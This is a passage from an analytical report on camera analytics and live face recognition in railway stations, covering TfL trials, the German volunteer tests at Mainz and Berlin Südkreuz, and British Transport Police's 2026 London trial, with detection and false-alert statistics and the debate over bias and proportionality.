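After the trial, Siwan Hayward, TfL's director of security, told the Evening Standard that the software had detected attempts to evade fares and that TfL would run another trial in a station. TfL later told O'Malley that it was still considering the design and scope of a second phase and had made no other decision about expansion.

Transport for London (TfL) has relied more on other methods in its work on fare evasion. *Revenue protection* (2025), a summary of its strategy, emphasises software that looks for irregular patterns in ticket data. Over the previous year, investigators using ticket data, CCTV and staff reports had identified more than 400 people who had avoided over £360,000 in fares. The summary mentions video analysis only as something that other cities use and TfL will investigate. Ticket data can't identify someone who pushes through a gate without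 a ticket, but it automatically links a suspect's journeys, a step that was slow and manual at Willesden Green.

Transport for London (TfL) now sends plain-clothes police officers to deal with people who force the gates. *TfL launches new targeted operation to crack down on persistent fare evasion* (2026) reports that the officers and TfL's own teams stopped 467 people and issued 156 penalty fares in the operation's first month. The announcement does not mention camera analysis at the gates. Separately, TfL is supporting a police trial of face recognition at selected stations to find people wanted for serious offences.

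Camera analysis has continued mainly to protect people at the platform edge. The BBC's *TfL aims to use more AI to improve platform safety* (2025) describes a trial at Custom House, a Docklands Light Railway station in east London, where software checks the rails for objects and has to ignore the trains. In August of that year, Transport for London's *Platform Train Interface (PTI) Safety Detection System* (2025) announced a planned £360,000 contract with Bosch for a trial on the Piccadilly line. The system combines video with ultrasonic sensors, which work without daylight, to detect falls and obstructions at the platform edge.

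TfL planned this trial in two phases. Bosch would first test the system without connecting it to live operations, and TfL would then decide whether to use it in a working station. The contract allows TfL to stop after the first phase.

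## Face recognition tests with volunteers in Mainz and Berlin

German police tested live face recognition at Mainz main station in 2006 and 2007 and at Berlin Südkreuz ten years later. They put photographs of consenting passengers on a watchlist and let these volunteers travel as usual. This avoided the problem Transport for London had at Willesden Green, where it couldn't say how many events its software had missed because nobody had a full list of what happened there. In Mainz, the systems recognised the volunteers only about 30% of the time on average, and the head of the federal criminal police advised against using the technology. In Berlin, the official figure was 80%, and critics accused the authorities of embellishing the results.

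### Volunteers as known targets

The volunteers carried radio transponders, which recorded when they passed through the test area. The testers compared this record with the software's alerts to count the misses and calculate a detection rate.

The method combines the main advantage of a staged test, known targets, with the light and crowds of a working station. But people on the watchlist are far more common in such a test than in police use. The testers can therefore apply the detection rate and the false positive rate to normal operation, with some caution, but not the precision.

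The thousands of recorded passages also come from only a few hundred people, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of passages by different people would be. Someone whose face the software handles badly may be counted as a new miss every morning.

### Mainz, 2006 to 2007

The Mainz test ran from October to the end of January. RFID Journal's *Germany’s BKA Uses RFID to Test Criminal-ID Software* (2006) describes six cameras covering an escalator and a staircase, software from three suppliers, and 200 volunteers with radio cards. The interior ministry had approved the project in February 2006. It seemed more urgent by the time the test started, because station video had helped police foil a plot to bomb regional trains that August.

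Schnober (2007) reports in *In die nächste Dimension* that Jörg Ziercke, president of the federal criminal police, considered the test's average detection rate of about 30% too low to recommend any system on the market to the ministry. The test had cost €200,000. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, gives a range of 30% to 60% for the detection rate.

The final report was much more optimistic than Ziercke. It concluded that the test had confirmed that face recognition was technically possible in police searches, and that a system in real use could recognise over 60% of listed people without much extra effort, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. These conclusions appear in *Biometric face recognition as a police search tool*, on the website of the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN).

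The two verdicts are compatible, because 30% was an average across the tested systems and 60% was a forecast for a better installation. One of the three systems had clearly outperformed the others, and the police would not have bought the two weaker ones. But the forecast also assumed that the operator could reduce the effects of light and movement, which had caused much of the difficulty. The federal criminal police (BKA) state in their short summary that automatic recognition in crowds works only under suitable conditions, particularly suitable lighting. Wanted people may pass through a station in poor light, and from October to January many commuters travel in the dark.

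The suppliers blamed the conditions too. Stefan Christ of Cognitec, which made one of the systems, told Schnober that lenses better suited to the changing light would have improved the results considerably. This is plausible, but it also means the test found a real fault. The project tested complete systems, cameras included, because a police force would have to use the whole system.

According to EUCPN, the final report recommended drawing people's eyes towards the cameras, for example with a marquee nearby, since more frontal images would increase correct matches and reduce false ones. The method would probably work best at entry checks, where staff can split up a crowd and people cooperate. In an open station, officers would have to be close by, because a person can become difficult or impossible to find within a minute.

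About 23,000 people a day passed the test area in Mainz, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 23 false alerts. The report considered this manageable if a person checked each match on a screen before anyone was stopped. There would still be many false alerts compared with correct ones, since at a detection rate of 60%, about 38 wanted people would have to pass every day for half of the alerts to be correct.

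### Two rounds at Südkreuz

The federal police, who are responsible for security at railway stations, ran the Berlin test from 1 August 2017 to 31 July 2018, using existing cameras belonging to Deutsche Bahn, the national railway. Chase (2017), in *Facial recognition surveillance test extended*, describes three laptops in a room above the station's western hall that scanned, round the clock, the faces of people coming down the escalator and stairs.

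A government answer published by the FDP-Fraktion (2018), the liberal party's group in parliament, puts the number of volunteers at 275, while other accounts give about 300. Any adult who regularly used the station could take part. Volunteers received a €25 shopping voucher, and the newspaper Jungle World reports that the three people recorded most often could win larger prizes.

In the first six months, the watchlist contained high-quality photographs. In the second six months, the police replaced them with several pictures of each volunteer taken from the station's own surveillance video. These pictures were less sharp and less well lit, and the police used them to test whether the software could recognize people from the kind of image that police often have of a suspect.

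Much of what is known about the results comes from *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018), the German federal government's reply to 26 questions from MPs of the left-wing party Die Linke, who quote the police's final report at length. In the first round, the three suppliers' systems combined had a detection rate of 76.7% and a false positive rate of 0.67%. The individual systems had an average detection rate of 68.5%. In the second round, the combined detection rate rose above 80% and the false positive rate fell to 0.34%. The police judged two of the three systems suitable for practical use.

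About 106,000 people a day used the station, and the test cameras recorded about 26,000 of them. The table shows how many false alerts each rate would produce in a day if the police scanned those 26,000 people or everyone in the station. It includes the Mainz forecast for comparison.

| System | Detection rate | False positive rate | False alerts, 26,000 people | False alerts, 106,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
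| Mainz, forecast | over 60% | 0.1% | 26 | 106 |
| Südkreuz, first round, combined | 76.7% | 0.67% | 174 | 710 |
| Südkreuz, second round, any system reports a match | over 80% | 0.34% | 88 | 360 |
| Südkreuz, second round, all systems must agree | about 67% | 0.00018% | one every three weeks | one every five days |

The MPs did a similar calculation for 90,000 passengers and got about 600 wrongly identified people a day. They also quoted a police estimate of 1,020 false alerts a day for 15 cameras and 15,000 people. The police must have made some further assumption, because 0.34% of 15,000 is only 51, and even 15,000 people at each of the 15 cameras would produce only 765.

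Longer watchlists would produce more false alerts. The police report mentioned about 600 Islamists whom the authorities considered dangerous and who were not in custody. The first-round list had 312 people. If false matches grew in proportion to the list, a list of 600 would raise the number of false alerts from that round's 174 a day to about 335.

### Any match or every match

Most of the argument about Südkreuz concerned how to combine the three systems. If the police act when any system reports a match, they catch more listed people but also get every system's false matches. If they act only when all three agree, they avoid most false matches but lose everyone whom even one system misses.

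Under the first rule, three systems that each recognise 68.5% of listed people should together recognise about 97% if their misses are unrelated. The combined figure in the first round was only 76.7%, so the systems must often have missed the same people at the same moment. The volunteer may have been looking at a phone, or somebody may have been standing in the way, so that the camera didn't capture a face for any of the algorithms to recognise.

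The second rule, which required the algorithms to agree, cut false positives by a factor of about 1,900, while the detection rate fell only from just over 80% to about two-thirds. This makes sense because a genuine match is correct for every algorithm, but when one algorithm mistakes a stranger for a listed person, the other two usually don't.

Suppose one wanted person passes the cameras each week. Under the first rule, the police would receive about 619 false alerts a week and probably the correct one too. Under the second rule, they would receive one false alert every three weeks and catch two out of three wanted people. The second rule looks much better for routine use.

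The false match rate of 0.00018% is uncertain because it corresponds to only about four false matches among the roughly 2 million people who passed the cameras on the days the police checked during the second round. The true rate could easily be more than twice as high. The measured rate also applies to a short watchlist and to pictures from this station.

Yet the police report leaned towards the first rule because a higher detection rate could significantly improve the chances of finding someone. When asked about this, the German government gave the example of a search for a suspect after a terrorist attack, or just before one. Officers might well accept hundreds of false alerts in such a search, but these would be harder to justify in routine policing. The government said it could not give a general figure for the extra work.

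### Why poorer photographs did better

Surprisingly, the systems did better with worse photographs. One likely reason is that the second set came from Südkreuz itself. The cameras had photographed the volunteers under the station's lighting and from its usual angles, so the reference pictures resembled the images that the software later had to match. This is the reverse of distribution shift, and police looking for a suspect would be less likely to benefit from it, because their picture would more often come from a shop, a phone or another town.

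When the MPs raised this objection, the German government replied that the cameras at Südkreuz were of a modern type that Deutsche Bahn also used at other stations. The pictures could therefore have come from elsewhere, it said, and it saw no effect on the test. But the government addressed only the type of camera, and camera height, the direction of the light and the position of the escalator would differ at another station. The police could have settled the matter by adding some pictures from elsewhere.

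The two rounds differed in season as well as in the photographs used. In the first round, the police evaluated only October to January, when people wear hats and scarves. The second round ran from February to July, when, according to the police report, light from behind the subject is more of a problem. The government answered that the test as a whole had covered every season, but this doesn't help in comparing the two rounds. The government also said that the police had not measured the effect of winter clothing, though individual samples suggested that hats and scarves did not fundamentally prevent recognition.

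The second round is therefore weak evidence that face recognition works with poor photographs. It shows that the software can recognise someone from earlier video of the same place, which could still be useful if a thief returned to the station where a camera had recorded the theft.

### Success or embellishment?

DW's *German controversy over video surveillance* (2019) quotes Horst Seehofer, the interior minister, as saying in October 2018 that "the system has proved itself so well that its broad implementation is now possible." His predecessor, Thomas de Maizière, had said after the first round of tests that he wanted the technology in stations and airports nationwide if the second round went well.

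The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, called the results unconvincing and deliberately embellished, and spoke of manipulation. One of its central complaints was that the headline figures combined three systems, although a police force might buy only one. This criticism is fair, because a buyer of one system should expect a rate closer to the first round's 68.5% than to 80%, and the German government had no estimate of what three would cost. "Manipulation" seems too strong, however, since the police published both the combined and the individual figures in their report, which is where the MPs got them.

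Critics also argued that the volunteers were too cooperative. A campaign alliance made this point in a press release on the website wastun and accused everyone involved of wanting to promote the technology from the start. The computer scientists' association FIfF had warned in 2017 that wanted people could avoid recognition by wearing sunglasses, caps or make-up, or simply by looking down at a phone. The volunteers had no reason to do so, and the prizes encouraged them to be recorded as often as possible.

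The German federal government replied that the police had given no instructions about behaviour and had told volunteers who asked to act naturally. It saw no reason to think that real use would produce different results. That is hard to accept for the detection rate, because the Mainz test had found that frontal images mattered, and a wanted person who knows about the cameras has good reason not to face them. This objection applies less to the false positive rate, which comes from ordinary passengers. But they were not quite a normal crowd, because the test areas were marked and people could walk around them.

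The reported false positive rate of 0.67% for the first round doesn't match the government's counts. For the days it checked in that round, the government gives 4,397 false positives among about 930,000 people, which is 0.47%. The police may have averaged the daily rates instead of dividing the totals, or left out some of the November passenger counts, which had been lost through transmission errors. The second-round counts, 6,760 false positives among about 2,010,000 people, do match the reported 0.34%.

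The government also lists 767 misses in the first round and 567 in the second. The police checked 6,835 transponder records in the second round. If each record represents one passage by a volunteer, and the misses are those of the combined system, the detection rate was about 92%, well above the official 80%. On the same assumptions, the first round's detection rate of 76.7% implies only about 3,300 passages, but the MPs write that the police checked about 6,000 records with a match. Either the counts or the rates must have been defined differently. An outside auditor could have resolved the discrepancy. Viktor Schlüter, who campaigns against face recognition, told Fortune (2020) he wanted independent audits and an open evaluation of the technology.

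The trial also did not show whether the systems worked equally well for everyone. The MPs asked for the volunteers' age, sex and skin colour, and for any differences in error rates. The German government gave no breakdown and said only that the group had been intended to mirror the station's passengers. Even with a breakdown, some groups among the about 300 volunteers would have been too small for a reliable comparison. The police couldn't inspect the algorithms, which were trade secrets.

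### Officers who never checked the alerts

The authorities' main answer to the false positives was that the software would only alert officers, who would compare the two pictures, notice any mistake and leave the passenger alone. This is a reasonable design, but when MPs asked how well officers had recognised false matches during the trial, the German government replied that this had not been part of the test.

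If officers did no better than the untrained volunteers Edakoth and colleagues tested, they would wrongly accept 7 to 19 of the second round's 88 daily false alerts.

The MPs suggested that checking would become harder as the watchlist grew. The government answered that an officer compares only two faces at a time, however long the list is. This is true, but a longer list is likely to contain closer lookalikes, which people find hardest to tell apart.

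When the government argued for the technology, it said that people watching monitors begin to miss details after 20 minutes. An officer who receives a false alert every few minutes has a different task, but it could also become tiring.

### A second project for behaviour and luggage

After face recognition, the second part of the plan for Südkreuz was to test software that detects dangerous situations, including people in need of help and abandoned objects. Deutsche Bahn was to lead this test. The government first expected it to start in October 2018, according to the FDP-Fraktion, and then postponed it to January 2019.

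It would have been interesting to compare these tests with those at Linate and Willesden Green, but it is unclear how well the software did. Volunteers with transponders would not have been enough for this kind of test, because the organisers would have needed people to act out the situations, with the limits of staged falls and staged bags.

### German practice in 2026

German police use face recognition most widely to search stored photographs of known people, which does not require live cameras. The federal criminal police have done this since 2008 and made almost 27,000 such searches in 2017. These searches avoid two of the main difficulties in Mainz, because investigators can choose the best available picture and police do not have to reach the suspect within a minute.

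Police have also begun to use live recognition in some investigations. In May 2024, the trade news site Biometric Update reported that German forces would use high-definition cameras and live face recognition to catch suspects. It also reported concern that the federal criminal police had tested recognition software on pictures of about three million people. The volunteers at Südkreuz, by contrast, had agreed to take part, though Biometric Update noted in 2025 that the cameras had also recorded ordinary passengers.

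The EU's AI Act now prohibits police from identifying people by their faces in real time in public places, except for certain serious crimes when it is strictly necessary and authorised. It also bans face databases built by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. Critics quoted by Biometric Update argue that German plans to let police compare suspects' faces with pictures online conflict with this ban.

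Seehofer's "broad implementation" would also need a firm basis in German law. For the trial, the government had relied on a general provision of the Federal Police Act. Most of that law dates from 1994, and a government bill to modernise it had reached the committee stage by July 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026).

Berlin has moved further on behaviour analysis. A change to the city's police law allows it, along with automated video surveillance, in places with a lot of crime. Verfassungsblog's *Try harder hilft selten* (2026) criticises the new rules as vague and says evidence of effectiveness is lacking. The interior committee of the city's parliament was still discussing the plans in a public session on 1 June 2026, according to the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll* (2026).

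## Live facial recognition at London railway stations in 2026

Between February and July 2026, British Transport Police (BTP), the force that covers Britain's railways, scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations. The software raised one alert, which was for the wrong person. One false alert is few for that many faces, and police at Berlin's Südkreuz station had achieved so few only by requiring three systems to agree. Campaigners still called the London trial a total failure. The trial figures can't show whether the software would have recognised a wanted person. The best evidence on that is from an earlier test in which the testers knew who was walking past.

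### 405 people on a watchlist

In the summer of 2022, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested NeoFace, a product of the Japanese company NEC. The test was for South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police (the Met), which covers most of London. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports that 405 people walked through ordinary crowds past police cameras over five days, four in London's West End and one in Cardiff. Most came from agencies that supply film extras, and the youngest were police cadets. Staff scanned a barcode on each person's badge after every pass, so the laboratory knew how many times each person had passed the cameras.

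The participants had to walk normally and not look down at a phone. Passers-by often do look at their phones, so the detection rates are probably somewhat too high.

The laboratory saved the video and ran it through the software later. To measure misses, it used a watchlist containing the participants and about 178,000 police custody photographs. To measure false positives, it took the participants off the list, so that any alert for one of them had to be wrong. The list was about 20 times as long as any the police had used, which made errors common enough to study. The laboratory could also try several thresholds on the same crowd:

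| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate, 178,000 photographs | Estimated false positive rate, 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | under 0.004% |

The last column assumes that false positives grow in proportion to the watchlist. Each measured rate is based on about 4,000 passes, so even when the result is zero, the true rate on the long list could be as high as about 0.075%.

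The laboratory also tried settings that let NeoFace examine poorer face images at its default threshold of 0.60. Detection rose to 89%, the figure Mansfield uses in his summary, and false positives rose slightly.

With those looser settings, the detection rate also varied with conditions on the day, from 83% on the most crowded day to 94% in Cardiff. On the crowded day, the software recognised people under 170 cm on 77% of their passes and taller people on 91%, probably because the crowd hid shorter people from the camera.

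The Cardiff result was nearly much worse. The cameras failed in 33 °C heat, and the police replaced them with a single camera without the usual calibration. It recorded smaller and less frontal faces, and detection dropped until the laboratory changed the settings and reran the video. In a live operation, anyone the system missed would have left before the video could be rerun.

### Differences between groups

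At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised Black women on 83% of passes and everyone else on 90%. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05), and Mansfield concludes that the system treats ethnic groups and both sexes equitably at this setting. That is a generous reading of a borderline result, and a larger test might have confirmed the difference. But the laboratory compared many groups without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the difference could also be due to chance.

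The evidence on false positives is clearer. At a threshold of 0.56, the software wrongly matched 33 participants at least once, and 22 of them were Black, although Black participants accounted for only 29% of the passes. At 0.64, there were no false positives for any group. Raising the threshold deals with the imbalance by removing nearly all the errors, but the software still tends to give some groups higher scores.

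Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, responded that the study confirmed "significant race and sex biases" and that it left police to choose settings that hide them. The group is right about race at low thresholds. The study gives little support for the claim about sex, since the participants wrongly matched at a threshold of 0.56 were 16 women and 17 men.

BTP set its threshold at 0.64, partly to reduce bias. But the laboratory gives detection rates for each group only at 0.60, and Mansfield warns that the differences between groups can change with the threshold. A high threshold reduces false alerts, but the system may still miss people in some groups more often than in others.

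### Which version the police used

The laboratory tested NeoFace V4, but British Transport Police (BTP) deployed NeoFace M40, according to Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial*. It is unclear whether M40 is the same algorithm under another name or a later one. BTP cites the laboratory's tests as a safeguard in its answers to common questions, but doesn't give the version. If M40 is newer, it is probably no less accurate, but the 79% detection rate is only a rough guide to its performance.

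Police in Essex made a more obvious mistake. They planned to set their threshold at "0.6 or above", citing the NPL study, but their software came from a different company, Corsight. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Big Brother Watch pointed this out. Each product calculates scores differently, so a threshold of 0.6 may be strict in one and lax in another. The National Physical Laboratory (2026) has since tested Corsight's software on the 2022 recordings.

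### Eighteen deployments and one alert

When BTP announced its trial in November 2025, Chris Casey, the officer in charge, said he was confident of achieving "similar results" to other forces, according to Biometric Update's *British Transport Police to trial live facial recognition on railway stations*. *BTP to trial use of live facial recognition at stations* (Jacques, 2025) reports that BTP promised to choose places where its data showed that serious offenders were likely to pass. The first deployment was at London Bridge on 11 February 2026.

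There is no room inside a station for the camera vans that other forces often use, so BTP put its cameras on the concourses. Signs marked the area, and passengers could walk around it. If the software raised an alert, two members of staff had to compare the faces, one after the other, before anyone approached the passenger.

The watchlist contained only custody photographs that British Transport Police (BTP) had taken itself, and only of people of interest to BTP. It excluded missing people and people wanted only by other forces. BTP's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) limits the watchlist mainly to people wanted for serious or violent offences and people subject to certain court orders.

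The results became public after Liberty Investigates obtained them. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports 18 deployments, more than 500,000 faces scanned, one false alert and no arrests resulting from alerts. The trial took nearly 100 hours of police time and cost more than £320,000, or about £18,000 per deployment. Later deployments may cost less if that sum includes reusable equipment.

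By 24 June, BTP had scanned over 330,000 faces and had its only alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The next 170,000 or so scans produced no alerts.

BTP replied that officers had made other arrests during the deployments, for offences including assault, theft and carrying a weapon, and had found people wanted by the courts and by other forces. None of these cases began with an alert. They are weak evidence for the technology, because officers in a busy station would probably have made some arrests without the cameras.

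### How rare the false alerts were

One false alert in 500,000 faces is a rate of 0.0002%. Because this rate is based on a single event, the 95% confidence interval is very wide, from about one in 20 million to one in 90,000. Even the highest rate in that range is far below the maximum of 0.1% that BTP's policy treats as acceptable, which would have meant 500 false alerts. The rate of the combined systems in the second round at Südkreuz would have meant 1,700.

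The high threshold helped limit false alerts. By the laboratory's estimates, a threshold of 0.60 and a watchlist of 10,000 people would have produced about 70 false alerts in a crowd of this size. BTP's watchlist was probably also shorter than 10,000, since its policy describes lists of several hundred to a few thousand people as typical.

Before the trial, BTP told passengers that, in the Met's experience, about "1 in 230,000 recognitions" was incorrect. This only makes sense as a false positive rate per face scanned, which does not measure precision.

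Big Brother Watch counted errors per alert instead. Professional Security's *Facial Recognition on London Underground* quotes the group's director, Silkie Carlo, as describing a "100 per cent fail rate". The figure is correct because the only alert was wrong, but a single wrong alert is compatible with a true precision of anything from 0% to 97.5%. It also can't show whether false alerts fall more heavily on one ethnic group.

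### How many wanted people could have passed

Nobody knows whether a listed person walked past the cameras, so the trial's detection rate is unknown. The table shows the chance of getting no correct alerts, depending on how good the software was and how many listed people passed it:

| Detection rate | 1 listed person passes | 3 pass | 10 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 21% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
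| 20% | 80% | 51% | 11% |

If the software worked as well as it did in the NPL test, probably no more than two listed people passed it in six months. If it caught only one in five listed people, about ten could have passed it. The calculation assumes that misses are unrelated. This is optimistic, because one badly placed camera could miss everybody on a given day.

### What other police forces found

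By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (2026). British Transport Police's results were unusual compared with theirs.

The Met told the High Court that it had used the technology 231 times in 2025, scanned around four million faces and made 801 arrests specifically because of it, according to City AM. Biometric Update reports a higher police figure of more than 1,100 arrests from 4.2 million faces, but that total may include arrests that didn't begin with an alert. In Western Australia, police scanned more than 900,000 faces using NeoFace M40, the software named in the BTP trial. They received 209 alerts and credited the deployments with 79 arrests in three months. The number of false alerts isn't given.

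Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists every deployment separately. On five days in central Manchester in November and December 2025, the force scanned about 130,000 faces and received 47 alerts, none of which it recorded as false.

Here are the arrests in each place, scaled to the number of faces BTP scanned:

| Place | Faces scanned | Arrests | Arrests per 500,000 faces |
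|---|---|---|---|
| London streets (the Met), 2025 | about 4,000,000 | 801 | 100 |
| Central Manchester, five days | about 130,000 | 14 | 54 |
| Western Australia | over 900,000 | 79 | about 44 |
| London stations (BTP) | over 500,000 | 0 | 0 |

Chance can explain a single day without a match. Surrey Police's *Live Facial Recognition* register shows five correct alerts in Redhill and none in Woking two weeks later, with watchlists and crowds of similar size. If people on the watchlists were equally common in both towns, a split that uneven would happen about one time in 16. But chance can't plausibly explain making no arrests when 44 were expected.

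A Home Office trial at a port had more mixed results. The ministry, which is responsible for immigration and policing, used the technology on people arriving at Holyhead in Wales on the ferry from Dublin. The Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025 (accessible)* (2026) gives a threshold of 0.64, the same as in the BTP trial. Over the first three days and ten sailings, the system scanned 2,038 faces and raised no alerts. On a later evening, it found someone among 450 faces. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* reports that the whole trial covered about 7,500 faces and led to two interventions and one "arrest or disposal", with no false alerts. It identifies the software as NeoFace V4.

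In February 2026 the Home Office returned to the route for three days with a longer watchlist of 6,535 suspected immigration offenders. It scanned thousands of passengers and found no matches, according to The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches*. The two Holyhead trials scanned too few faces for their results to contradict each other. They also provide weaker evidence about false alerts than BTP's trial does, since no false alerts in 7,500 faces is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.04%.

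### Watchlist, place or missed faces

The high threshold is a poor explanation for BTP's lack of matches. In the NPL test, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64 lowered the detection rate by only six percentage points. If people on the watchlist had made up the same share of the crowd at BTP's cameras as at the Met's, BTP's detection rate would have had to be close to zero to produce no correct alerts.

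British Transport Police's (BTP) system could have missed people. A typical camera can only cope with three or four people side by side, according to BTP's policy, and a concourse is much wider than that. If too many faces appear at once, the software may skip frames and miss people. Hardware can also fail, as it did at Willesden Green, where a broken processor made the station look quiet for days. But BTP's system was counting faces throughout, so it had not broken down completely, and software of the same name had found people in Western Australia.

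The watchlist is a more likely cause. BTP later said it had begun with "a more limited watchlist" and enlarged it gradually. Its statement about other arrests suggests that wanted people were in the stations, but those wanted only by other forces could not have triggered an alert because BTP had left them off the list.

Manchester's register gives an idea of how much the length of a list affects the alert rate. The force received one alert for every 4,700 faces in the city centre when about 2,900 people were listed, and one for every 2,400 when about 9,000 were, so tripling the list roughly doubled the alert rate. Even at the lower rate, BTP would have received more than 100 alerts, so a moderately short list would not be enough to explain its result.

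The watchlist also has to include people who are likely to pass the cameras. Manchester's police were probably looking for local people in a shopping area. London's main stations draw passengers from all over the country, and someone who robbed a passenger at one of them may not return for years. The Manchester force also tried the system at Bolton Interchange, a transport hub, and got no alerts, but it scanned only 3,204 faces there. Even at the city-centre alert rate, a crowd that size would produce no alerts about half the time.

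Timing may also have played a part. Cameras that run for a few hours miss anyone who travels in the evening, and BTP announced its dates and places in advance, so a wanted person could stay away. But the trial in Western Australia was also overt, so public notice alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

### The missing measurements

BTP may already have the figures needed to distinguish between these explanations. Its policy provides for a "Blue Watchlist" of police staff who walk past the cameras at the start of a deployment, and BTP acknowledges there that it can't measure the detection rate without such known people. German police had used volunteers for the same purpose in Mainz and Berlin. If ten staff had walked past twice at each of the 18 deployments, BTP would have 360 passes, enough to estimate the detection rate to within about four percentage points. The estimate would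 be somewhat less precise if the same ten took part every time.

The policy requires staff to record and report this rate, but does not include it in the list of results to publish after each deployment. That list includes the threshold, the number of faces, the size of the watchlist and every type of alert. The public can therefore learn how often the system wrongly flagged people who were not on the watchlist, but not how often it recognised people who were.

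A high detection rate among the staff would suggest that the watchlist or the choice of stations explained the lack of alerts. BTP could then test the watchlist by adding people wanted by other forces while keeping the stations and hours the same. If alerts appeared, the earlier list was probably why there had been none. BTP could test the site by running the same list on a concourse and in a nearby shopping street.

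BTP could also look for missed matches in its ordinary station video, which it keeps for up to 31 days. If officers arrest someone on the watchlist within that time, they could check whether the person had passed the facial recognition cameras unnoticed. They could start with the wanted people whom officers found during the deployments without an alert. Each of these people was not on the watchlist, did not pass the cameras, or was missed by the software.

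### The Met's trials before 2020

The Met's first trials had led to similar headlines several years earlier. Techdirt's *London Metropolitan Police Deploy Facial Recognition Tech Sporting A 100% Failure Rate* describes one deployment that produced no arrests and a single stop, caused by a false positive. It also criticizes the deployment because nobody knew how many wanted people the system had missed or how many faces it had scanned. BTP now counts the faces, so the rate of false alerts can at least be measured.

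The software has improved a great deal since then, mainly by making fewer false matches. Mansfield reports average results for an earlier version of NeoFace from four deployments with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 people. It recognised 72% of listed people, not far below the 79% at BTP's threshold, but its false positive rate of about 0.1% would have produced 500 false alerts in the BTP trial.

The legal problems have proved harder to solve. According to Statewatch's *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, an independent report by Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray found the Met's trials unlawful, with serious operational failures. That was an academic opinion, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used face recognition unlawfully, because officers had too much discretion over where to use it and whom to look for. BTP's policy cites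 this ruling in its rules on who may go on a watchlist. These strict rules are a safeguard, but they probably also reduced the number of people the cameras could find.

### Was it worth scanning half a million people?

The police argue that the intrusion is slight and the possible benefit is large. The software immediately deletes the images of people who don't match, and an officer decides what to do about every alert. The Met's lawyer compared finding wanted people in London to looking for needles in an "exceptionally dense haystack", a task poorly suited to officers' memories. The Met's arrests show that the method can work.

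Transport for London, which backs the trial, stresses the problem of sexual offences. In its survey of 150 girls aged 13 to 16, 77% had experienced unwanted sexual behaviour on a public transport journey in the previous year. The survey is a strong case for action, but a weaker one for face recognition. The technology might help catch known offenders who return, but it can't stop an offender the police have not yet identified.

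Opponents object to the scanning itself as well as to its results. Big Brother Watch describes it as a digital police line-up that commuters join without realising, and wants BTP to abandon it. The Met stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge in 2024 after a false match and held him for about half an hour. He has challenged that force in the High Court. His case shows that a false match can have serious consequences for one person even when the false positive rate is tiny, and that a human check doesn't always prevent them.

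Complaints about discrimination also concern where police use the technology. Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* (2026) reports research by Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, who found that over half of the Metropolitan Police's deployments in 2024 were in areas with higher-than-average Black populations. Even software with equal error rates across racial groups would scan Black Londoners more often if deployed this way. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports polling in which most Londoners had concerns about the technology, including errors, racial bias and privacy.

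Fraser Sampson, a former government commissioner for biometrics who is now a director of the face recognition company Facewatch, accepts that the technology works. He told Liberty Investigates that a shop succeeds if it keeps offenders out, whereas the police need arrests, and by that measure the trial did not seem "very fruitful". He thinks the police have to show that each use is proportionate. On the results so far, BTP has not shown this, since scanning half a million people did not lead it to anyone it was looking for.

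A longer watchlist could change the result. At the Met's arrest rate, the same £320,000 would have led to about 100 arrests, at £3,200 each. But the easiest way to get more matches is to add people wanted for less serious offences, and BTP justified the trial by saying it would look only for people linked to serious crime. Garbett has noted that nearly every watchlist in use is longer than the one before it. BTP could avoid some of this problem by adding serious offenders wanted by other forces.

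### Into the Underground

British Transport Police (BTP) extended its six-month trial to November and added Underground stations. It first used the cameras on the Underground at Victoria on 11 August, and it used them at King's Cross St Pancras on 20 August. According to BTP's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*, deployments would alternate between Underground and mainline stations to show how the technology performs in a different setting.

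BTP says it has been changing its equipment, procedures, locations and watchlist during the pilot. If the Underground cameras find more wanted people, it will be hard to tell whether the new setting or another change was responsible unless BTP publishes the details of each deployment. It has promised a full assessment at the end of the pilot, but does not appear to have released final results by early December 2026.

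## Robots among passengers

In March 2016, a robot 193 cm tall and weighing 250 kg led passengers between gates at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. A machine of that size changes how people around it behave, whereas most people could ignore the cameras at London's stations. People near the robot step aside, stop to look or stand in its way, and its software has to handle these reactions.

The robot came from SPENCER, a three-year EU research project that began in 2013. The Dutch airline KLM had suggested it because inexperienced passengers were getting lost and missing connections, which cost the airline money. The budget was €4.3 million, about €3.2 million of it from the EU, according to the University of Twente's *Robot Spencer accompanies first passengers at Schiphol airport*. According to the official description on CORDIS, KLM was to deploy the robot to manage the flow of transfer passengers.

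### Maps, people and paths

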